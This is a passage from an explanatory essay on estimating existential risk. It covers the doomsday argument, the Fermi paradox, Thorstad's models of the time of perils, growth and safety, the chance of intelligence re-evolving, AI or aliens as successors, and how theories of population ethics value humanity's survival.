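The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, up from 5% for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because such a failure is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the original question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered after more than two further years of AI progress, so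 the results don't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

Reports can also misstate what the answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

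Definitions can also hide disagreement. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the human population below a million or the world economy at a small fraction of its present size. Permanent AI control that kept billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count, although it could well be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Someone could therefore give a low estimate and still be quite worried about AI.

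### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument puts a rough limit on how many people will ever live and how long humanity will last. About 117 billion people have been born, according to the Population Reference Bureau. If your place in the order of births is random, you have a 95% chance of coming after the first 5% of all humans. In that case, the total will stay below 117 billion ÷ 0.05, or 2.34 trillion. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in about 17,000 years.

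A more careful version begins with whatever you already believe about the dangers. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that humanity will end after 200 billion births, and a 90% chance that it will reach 200 trillion. Someone picked at random from the smaller total is a thousand times as likely to have exactly your place in the order. Multiplying each probability by these relative likelihoods gives

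**early end : late end = 0.1 × 1,000 : 0.9 × 1 = 100 : 0.9,**

so the probability of an early end rises from 10% to more than 99%.

Newberry gives the main reply, that a larger population offers more chances for you to exist. Philosophers call this principle the self-indication assumption. Here it multiplies the odds of the late end by 1,000, which restores the original probabilities of exactly 10% and 90%. Bostrom objects that the principle would let philosophers settle questions in physics by reasoning alone. If two theories of the universe fitted the data equally well, and one implied a trillion times as many observers, the principle would make that theory almost certain.

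The argument also depends on who counts as human. Human births could stop without a disaster if our descendants no longer counted as human, or if people had fewer children. Because so much about the doomsday argument is disputed, it is a poor basis for estimating existential risk.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. A civilisation that spread from star to star, even slowly, would have had time to cross the galaxy, yet we see no sign of one, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

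The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely unlikely. He called this the Great Filter. We have already passed it if the unlikely step was the origin of life or of intelligence, but it is still ahead of us if civilisations almost always destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we should not be surprised to see no sign of other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for a series of factors, such as how many planets are suitable and how often life begins on one. But nobody knows how often life begins, even to within many orders of magnitude, and a single best guess leaves out this uncertainty. Suppose our galaxy has ten billion suitable planets,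 and a civilisation arises either on one in a million of them or on one in 10²⁰, with equal probability. The expected number of civilisations is about 5,000, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

Sandberg and colleagues replaced each best guess with a range of values that reflected what scientists know. Given that we have seen no sign of other civilizations, they estimated a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

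On this view, the silence mainly suggests that life or intelligence is rare, because those were the most uncertain factors. Self-destruction explains the silence less well, because even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the other 1% could still be numerous enough to notice. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival. It also gives no reassurance about nuclear war, pandemics or AI. Finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth could revive the worry, because the origin of life would seem much less unlikely and an obstacle still ahead of us more plausible.

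## Whether the danger will pass

Getting through this century would not secure a long future if later centuries were just as dangerous. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 held for every century, the chance of lasting 20 centuries would be

**(5/6)²⁰ ≈ 2.6%,**

and the chance of lasting a million years would be less than 1 in 10⁷⁹⁰.

Under any constant risk, however small, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the centuries pass. Humanity has a good chance of a very long future only if the risk falls fairly fast. If the risk per century fell from 1/6 to 1/7 to 1/8 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be 5/(*n* + 5), which is only 5% after 95 centuries. If it halved every century from 1/6, humanity would have about a 70% chance of lasting until physical limits ended its history.

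### What a safer century is worth

Many people argue that governments should spend more on preventing existential catastrophe because the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that a high risk usually weakens their case. He starts from a simple model by Ord in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. Every existential catastrophe in the model is extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

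Let *V* be the expected value of the future. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces a future just like the one it faced before, which is again worth *V*. So

***V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.**

If existential risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, the expected value of the future is equal to that of only five centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk stays at 1 in 1,000.

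Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. The cut therefore adds

***fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.**

The level of risk cancels out, so a 10% cut adds 0.1*v* whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. The first cut raises the chance of survival by ten times as much, but the future it might save is worth a tenth as much.

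A cut measured in percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point adds 0.5*v* if the risk is 2%, but only 0.05*v* if it is 20%. Lasting reductions don't add much either. At a constant risk of 1 in 6, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century adds about two-thirds of *v*.

Prevention is still valuable, because a tenth of all the good in a century of human life is an enormous amount. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, far beyond that of anything we could do about poverty or disease.

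### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might typically go through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the present period.

Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. The centuries after this one are then worth 9,999*v*, so surviving this century is worth 10,000*v* in all. A 10% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 1/60, which adds

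**1/60 × 10,000*v* ≈ 167*v*.**

If the risk stayed at 1 in 6, the same cut would add 0.1*v*. The assumption about later centuries makes the cut more than 1,600 times as valuable.

The danger also has to pass soon. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 1 in 6 per century while the danger lasts.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
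|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.7*v* | 17*v* | 167*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8*v* | 80*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.15*v* | 0.6*v* | 5*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long life if they survive that period. The person at risk for a weekend should try hard to lower today's risk. The person at risk for a year will almost certainly die before it ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

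### If later centuries are worth more

Later centuries might have more people or better lives. At a constant risk of 1 in 6, the 10% cut is worth 0.6*v* by Thorstad's formulas if the *n*th century is worth *n* times as much as this one, 6.6*v* if it is worth *n*² times as much, and 109*v* if it is worth *n*³ times as much. Growth would be roughly cubic if settlers spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that this will begin soon, and notes that demographers expect the population to shrink. In all three cases, a lower risk would still make the cut more valuable.

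But value might grow much faster and then level off. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, one reader suggested that a century could eventually be worth a billion times as much as ours because a later civilisation could use much more of the Sun's energy. If humanity reached that level after ten centuries, the 10% cut would be worth about 16 million *v*, even if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 forever. If it took a hundred centuries, the cut would be worth only about 1.3*v*, because humanity would almost certainly die out first. Someone who expects constant high risk can still think survival astronomically important if they also expect an enormous expansion soon.

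### Cumulative and background risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that some well-known calculations leave out the dangers of later centuries. Bostrom, for example, multiplied his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth by a cut in existential risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, and concluded that the cut was worth at least 100 million lives.

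Those 10¹⁶ lives would take a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad objects that the calculation works only for a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in that period. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk below about 2 in a million per century. People alive today have little control over risks in the distant future, so they would depend on their successors to keep the risk low. If the goal were an average of one in a million and our generation ran a risk of 1 in 10, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

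Thorstad also argues that some calculations ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers that a measure leaves in place. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years without such a catastrophe. On their highest estimate of the danger, 2% per century, the programme costs about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the total existential risk from all causes is 20% in every century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces biological risk only this century, it rises to $250. Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health charities at around $100 per year of life saved.

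These corrections assume that the total risk stays high. If it fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the programme would cost about 20 cents per year of life even if it worked for only one century. If later risk were close to zero, Bostrom's calculation would also be roughly right, because cutting this century's risk would be almost the same as cutting cumulative risk. Thorstad's criticism therefore shows how much such estimates depend on the time of perils, which he mostly sets aside in that paper. There may also be errors that make the estimates too low, and a contributor to the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* suspects that Thorstad has put less effort into looking for factors that would raise them.

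### Reasons to expect lower risk

Lowering the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce it about 1,700-fold. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the published version he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

Space settlement is one reason for hope, because a single disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. If five worlds each had an independent 1-in-6 risk per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be 1 in 7,776, but the real risks would not be independent. An asteroid can't hit two planets, but natural hazards make up very little of Ord's total. An engineered disease could travel between planets on a spaceship, and a hostile AI that had conquered Earth would probably take Mars too. If dangers that would reach every settlement pose a 1% risk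 per century, adding settlements can't bring the total below 1%. Settling other stars would give better protection, since the distances might give people years of warning, but Thorstad expects settlement on that scale to take many millennia. Some writers also fear that rival settlements would go to war.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that could mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why humanity should become wiser quickly or how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so much. He argues that a country with 5% of the world's people already has a stake in preventing extinction, so prevention would be at most twenty times as important to the government of a united world. He adds that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

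Thorstad's figure of twenty, though, limits how much more a government would care, not how much safer the extra concern would make us. One reader of the earlier version pointed out that engineers often reduce the chance of failure by very large factors, as they have with aircraft. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

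New technology could protect us from particular dangers, as vaccines do, but it can also create new ones. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Thorstad, following Ord, thinks this misuse may be a greater danger than natural asteroid impacts.

Thorstad leaves AI out of *High risk, low reward* because he thinks it needs a longer treatment. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critic of Thorstad argues that we would face the danger from superintelligent AI only once. It would be over if such AI proved impossible or if we survived its arrival. But the end of that danger would not be enough by itself. If the 1 in 10 risk that Ord estimates for AI disappeared after this century and the other risks stayed the same, each later century would still carry a risk of about 1 in 15. The 10% cut would then be worth about 0.25*v*.

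The critic adds that a benevolent AI might gain enough control over the world to remove the other dangers too. It would have to remove them permanently, and an AI with that much power could also impose a dictatorship that nobody could escape. AI is the technology most likely to end the danger soon, but it also accounts for most of the risk in Ord's estimate.

### Wealth that buys safety

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) offers an economic reason to expect the risk to rise and then fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. A richer society should therefore give up more consumption for safety. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

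Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model blames the risk on consumption, while most of the feared dangers come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, respond with a model in which technology causes the danger. Technology, *A*, sets the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses what share of it, *x*, people actually consume. The planner gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection. With a constant *k*, the annual risk is

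**risk = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1.**

If *x* stays the same, better technology always raises the risk. But because β is greater than α, society can reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

At first people are poor and want to consume more, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the risk rises. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, until the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the expected loss from the added danger. Whether the risk then falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the benefit of consuming 1% more shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off at a positive amount. The acceptable risk therefore shrinks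 towards zero too, fast enough to leave that chance. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economic research. In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% per year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. The simulation is an illustration, not a forecast, because they chose several of the other numbers to make the curve easy to see.

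The model also gives a reason to favour faster growth. If the danger comes from having certain technologies, faster progress shortens the time spent in the dangerous stage. In the simulation, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, while permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable. But if the danger comes from developing new technologies, as in the economist Charles Jones's models of AI, stopping development altogether is safest and the effect of speeding it up is unclear. In the newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

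Real governments may behave very differently from the planner. Each country bears only part of the loss from a global catastrophe, so each is tempted to leave prevention to others. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they become. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have shown how the danger could pass even if technology keeps making the world more dangerous, but they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their results. How likely the danger is to pass depends on whether countries can cooperate, which growing wealth doesn't guarantee.

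### Fear and impatience

Fear of extinction could also make people less willing to invest in the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of one's own death, *m*, with the risk of human extinction, *M*. A selfish person, who may die either way, values consumption a year from now at (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) times its value today. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a population of constant size, the factor is just 1 − *M*, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

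If such a person thinks the extinction risk is 0.1% per year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 90% of its full value. If they come to think the risk is 1%, the benefit counts for about 37%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely still. The one exception they allow is that people might support a measure if convinced it would work, because they would then expect a lower risk.

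This exception may cover many cases. If consumption is constant, the sum in the paper's model works like Thorstad's simple model, where a 10% cut in the present period's risk is worth the same however high the risk is. The paradox therefore applies mainly to prevention that pays off slowly, such as building institutions. The paper is also purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that people who learn about extinction risk become less patient.

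### How likely the time of perils has to be

Nobody needs to be sure that the danger will pass to take the possibility seriously. If there is a probability *p* that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and otherwise it stays at 1 in 6, the 10% cut is worth

***p* × 167*v* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1*v*.**

This comes to about 17*v* if *p* is 10% and 1.8*v* if it is 1%. If *p* is one in a million, the possibility adds almost nothing, unless the safe centuries would be vastly more valuable than ours.

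In a reply to readers, Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis could give prevention astronomical value. But he thinks that without a good argument for the hypothesis, we should put its probability lower, perhaps below one in a billion, since few quantities rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever. He also sees doubt about the hypothesis as one of several doubts that could each reduce the value of prevention by a few orders of magnitude.

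One reader answered that our survival so far shows the risk was low for most of history. If it is high now, it must either stay high or fall again, and staying high is not obviously much more likely. Others pointed out that the risk could also fluctuate. The first reader then conceded that such considerations might justify being 90% to 99.9% sure that the hypothesis is false, but not much more. Odds of a billion to one against it seem too extreme, because wealth, AI and distant settlements could each reduce the risk.

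Thorstad's stronger point is that the risk must stay low. Suppose it falls to 1 in 10,000 per century but returns to 1 in 6 for one century in every twenty. If humanity survived this century, it would then last only about 120 more centuries on average. The 10% cut would be worth about 2*v* instead of 167*v*.

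## What would come after humanity

The models above treat extinction as the end of everything valuable. But something else might build a civilisation in humanity's place, and the loss would then be smaller. Let *V* be what humanity's future would be worth if nothing could replace it, and let *q* be the chance of a replacement that is just as valuable. Then

**loss from extinction = (1 − *q*) × *V*.**

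If *V* is 100 and *q* is 20%, the loss is 80. A 40% chance of a successor half as valuable also makes *q* 20%, so the loss is the same. If the successor would be worse than nothing, *q* is negative and the loss is greater than *V*.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?* (2025) distinguishes three positions on human extinction. "Equivalence views" hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so having a successor makes no difference. "Further-loss views" hold that extinction is also bad because of what it prevents, so it matters what succeeds humanity. "Pro-extinctionist" views hold that extinction would be better.

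### Could intelligence evolve again?

Most animals would probably survive an engineered pandemic, because pathogens seldom jump between distantly related species, as Mogensen notes. Animal life might then have about a billion years left.

Evolution sometimes repeats itself. Big Think describes a rail that flew from Madagascar to the atoll of Aldabra, became flightless there, and died out when the sea covered the island. More rails later flew over from Madagascar, and their descendants became flightless too. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks self-aware intelligence is a likely outcome of evolution, but his fellow palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought a rerun of life's history would turn out entirely differently. In *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?*, Bussiere (2016) points out that evolution favours intelligence only where it helps animals survive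 and reproduce. Ord told Big Think that re-evolution is a real safety net, but "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

The main quantitative evidence is how long intelligence took to appear on Earth. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that this took roughly as long as the Sun will last in total, although nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared here long ago. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Almost no planet would then produce it, and the few that did would tend to produce it late in their star's life.

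*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) treats the path to intelligence as a sequence of up to four random events: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It estimates which average waiting times fit the fossil dates, allowing for the fact that observers arise only on planets where the sequence finished. With three or four events, about 99% of the probability falls on waiting times so long that a planet like the Earth would have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence.

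Surviving animals, however, would start near the end of that sequence, since they already have complex cells and sex. Only the last event would have to happen again. If it takes *β* years on average and *T* years remain, the chance is

**P(intelligence evolves again) = 1 − e^(−*T*/*β*).**

Land vertebrates had existed for about 340 million years when human intelligence appeared. If that is the average wait for comparable intelligence to evolve, the chance of it evolving again within a billion years is about 95%. The chance falls to about 10% if the average wait is 10 billion years, and to 0.1% if it is a trillion.

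Our own history gives little evidence for choosing among these three waits. If we assume that intelligence appeared at some point in the 1.34 billion years available to land vertebrates, the date it appeared is only about 1.5 times as likely under the shortest wait as under the longest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled a similar case, in which intelligence had to wait for land vertebrates, which had to wait for oxygen. Short waits became more probable, but waits that made intelligence less likely than one in a trillion still had more than 60% of the probability. The researchers acknowledge that this result depends on the range of waits they initially allowed, which extended to 10 billion billion years.

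They also accept that the self-indication assumption would rule out extremely slow rates. Anyone who uses that assumption to dismiss the doomsday argument should therefore be more hopeful about re-evolution.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that any of the steps was improbable. They argue that intelligence could not evolve until the environment was suitable. About 90% of the Earth's history passed before the air held enough oxygen for humans, according to The Space Review. A step that happened only once may also have been easy, if the first lineage to take it kept all others from taking it. Humans may have done this by driving rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers dispute that. If they did, our disappearance would give other species a chance to evolve human-like intelligence.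 Crows and octopuses use tools, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably a tiny worm. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps Carter's model but adds the hundreds of millions of years that the planet needed to respond to each major innovation. That leaves two or three hard steps. Watson's candidates include oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells, both of which happened well over a billion years ago. If the hard steps happened that long ago, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still fairly likely to evolve again on Earth.

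I don't think this evidence can narrow the chance of re-evolution much, and re-evolution is only the first requirement. The new species would also have to develop advanced technology, survive the dangers that came with it, and use its future well. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance, *q* would be about 6%. The delay itself would matter little, since setting out for other galaxies 300 million years late would shrink the reachable volume by only about 5%.

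### AI as an heir

If AI systems displaced humanity, a successor would already exist. Digital minds that people create count as Earth-originating life, so humanity could die out while Earth-originating life continued. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense would depend on what the AI systems did with the future.

The value of a future without humans would also depend on whether our successors mattered morally. Mogensen lists several views about what gives a being moral status. Many philosophers require the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Others think any conscious experience may be enough, and still others think preferences may be enough without consciousness. An AI that pursued goals but experienced nothing would matter only on the last view. On the others, a galaxy full of such systems would be worth no more than an empty one, unless they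 allowed beings who did matter to exist there too.

The value of a successor also depends on what we wanted to survive. Some philosophers think extinction is bad because humanity is a valuable existing thing that deserves to be conserved. On this view a successor must resemble us in mind and body, and Mogensen observes that even our own descendants might not qualify if they became alien enough. Other people care about which values govern the future. Our values are no doubt mistaken in many ways, but improving on them may offer a better chance of a good future than leaving it to nature or to a species that starts from scratch. Successors could then differ from us in any way, provided they changed for good reasons. An AI that developed from human ideas and kept correcting them could be a worthy successor on this second view, but not on the first.

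Some writers would welcome such heirs. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Shiller (2017) goes furthest in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if this requires little sacrifice from us, and that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial beings with better lives than ours.

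That argument is little reassurance about a hostile takeover. Shiller imagines people choosing their successors' traits and sacrificing little themselves. In a takeover, people would have failed to choose those traits and might be killed. A system's willingness to kill billions of people to get its way would also be some evidence that its values were bad.

Still, a bad origin doesn't guarantee a worthless future. The usual example of a worthless future is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* calls this a stereotype and suspects it explains much of the belief that a future run by unaligned AIs would have very little value. These AIs might have richer goals, and they might be conscious. But they might also create vast numbers of suffering minds because those minds were useful.

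Suppose an AI's future has a 30% chance of being half as good as ours and a 10% chance of being as bad as ours would have been good, and is otherwise worth nothing. Then *q* is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 5%. If the chance of the terrible future is 20% instead, *q* is −5%, and the takeover is worse than an extinction that leaves nobody behind.

### If others are already on their way

Aliens might also take the space we left empty. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and keep other civilisations like ours from arising there.

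The model has three unknowns: how often grabby civilisations arise, how steeply the chance of one arising grows with time, and how fast they spread. The second comes from Carter's reasoning that if life must pass *n* hard steps, the chance that it has done so by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. Hanson and colleagues take *n* = 6 as their middle estimate, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Since 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, most civilisations should appear much later than ours did.

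"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that we are early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who arises in empty space has to arise before then. If our date is typical of such origins, it shows roughly how often they happen. We see no grabby civilisations in the sky, which suggests that they expand fast. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, as patches mostly larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so hardly anyone has time to see them coming.

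Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light and already hold 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

If we would eventually meet other expanding civilisations, less depends on our survival. At the assumed density of galaxies, about 38 billion lie within the distance that light leaving the Earth today can ever cover, so even 30 million galaxies would be less than a thousandth of what we might have hoped to settle. And if we died out, others would eventually take much of our share, though they would need about twice as long to reach the Earth as to meet us halfway. If they used the space as well as we would have, the loss would mainly be the value of the time before they arrived. If their civilisations were as likely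 to be bad as good, they would on average make up for none of the loss.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain our early date differently, by predicting that planets around small, long-lived stars are more than 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than the Earth. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like ours, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, which avoid most of the problems with such stars. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, our early date is much less puzzling. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might spread without visibly changing much, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that no one is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes might be subtle, and accept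 that their estimate of the expansion speed would then fail.

Doubt about the model also limits how far it can lower the stakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody else is coming, and that value is proportional to the number of galaxies. The expected loss from our extinction is then still about half of what it would be if we were certainly alone, because there is over a thousand times as much to lose if nobody else is coming as there is if others are.

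A destructive AI that spread through space could make the loss larger. If a pandemic wiped us out, aliens could still settle our region, but the AI would occupy it and might stop new civilisations from arising there. Our descendants might have done that too, so only the harm beyond what they would have caused counts. For example, the AI might settle worlds that they would have left alone, or attack neighbours with whom they would have lived in peace.

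### Equal deaths, unequal losses

The table compares five ways everyone alive could die. The figures are invented, with *V* again set at 100. The assumptions are that aliens would eventually create 20 in our region if they found it open, and that another intelligent species on Earth would add 10 on average.

| Cause of extinction | Value of what follows | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that spares other animals | 10 + 20 = 30 | 70 |
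| Disaster that kills all complex animals | 20 | 80 |
| AI that spreads and creates nothing of value | 0 | 100 |
| The same AI, if it also does 15 of harm to neighbours | −15 | 115 |
| AI that spreads and has nearly as good a future as ours | 90 | 10 |

The first four losses differ by less than a factor of two, but the estimated probabilities of their causes can differ far more. Ord's figure for unaligned AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Probability will therefore usually matter more than succession in deciding which danger to work on. A successor cuts the loss tenfold only if *q* reaches 90%, and AI is the only candidate here that anyone could plausibly rate so highly. Someone who did would consider a pandemic a much greater loss than an AI takeover, even if both killed everyone.

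## How population ethics values survival

The invented figures in the last table gave humanity's future a value of 100. Whether the true figure is positive depends on how well future people and animals will live, and on axiology. Two people could agree about how well every future life will go and still disagree about whether survival would be better than extinction, because they disagree about what an extra life adds to the value of an outcome.

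A small example shows how theories of population ethics differ. If humanity survives, 100 more people will live, 90 with a lifetime welfare of +5 and 10 with −5. If it dies out, none of them will exist. No one else is affected either way.

### Adding up welfare

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. If *N* people ever live and *u*₁ to *u*_N are their welfare levels, then

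**value = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*_N.**

On the total view, 90 lives at welfare 5 and 10 at −5 add 90 × 5 − 10 × 5 = 400, so survival is better than extinction. A good life adds the same amount however many people already exist. If future lives would be good, then in Parfit's comparison, a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99%.

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On this view, for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people with a welfare of +100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while eleven trillion people at +0.1 each have a total of 1.1 trillion. Parfit imagined people in the larger population who never suffer but have nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

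Mogensen notes that the same reasoning could count against human survival. Human civilisation displaces wild animals, and if it displaces enough of them, the lost welfare could exceed that of the people who replace them, even if the animals' lives are only just worth living. But only our descendants could protect the biosphere from the brightening Sun, so human survival might increase the total number of animals that ever live.

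Some philosophers still add up everyone's welfare but divide it into higher goods such as autonomy and understanding (*a*) and simple pleasures and pains (*b*). On this lexical version, the outcome with the larger total of *a* is better, and *b* only breaks ties. A population of people whose welfare (*a*, *b*) is (100, 0) is then better than any number of people at (0, 1), which avoids the repugnant conclusion.

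The lexical version also implies that some good lives can outweigh any number of bad ones, if the bad ones are bad only in *b*. Mogensen applies this to the argument that extinction would be good because of how people treat farmed chickens. If a chicken's life is only slightly worse than nothing, one could hold that no number of such lives outweighs the best human lives. But in its simplest form, the view implies that the smallest amount of a higher good outweighs unlimited agony. The philosopher Jacob Nebel limits this by giving higher goods absolute priority only when the difference in them is large enough.

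Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to subtract a fixed amount, *c*, for each person:

**value = (*u*₁ − *c*) + (*u*₂ − *c*) + … + (*u*_N − *c*).**

Under critical-level utilitarianism, adding a person at the critical level *c* makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If *c* is zero, the view is the same as total utilitarianism. The philosopher John Broome sets *c* above the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it (Bykvist 2007). With a critical level of 4, the 90 good lives in the example contribute 1 each and the 10 bad ones −9 each, for a total of 0. With a critical level of 5, the total is −100. A small change in *c* can therefore turn survival from neutral to bad, even though nine in ten people would be glad to be alive.

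The drawback is that adding some lives worth living makes the world worse. If *c* is 4, ten people at +3 contribute −10, while one person at −5 contributes −9. Creating the one miserable person would then be better than creating the ten people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

Animals raise a further problem for critical-level theories. Most wild animals probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. Their existence would then make the world worse, and people's reduction of their numbers would count in favour of human survival. Blackorby and colleagues (2005) suggest a lower level for animals with little sense of their own past and future, down to zero for those that live only in the present. But if ants have a critical level of zero, a large enough number of ants with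 lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of flourishing people.

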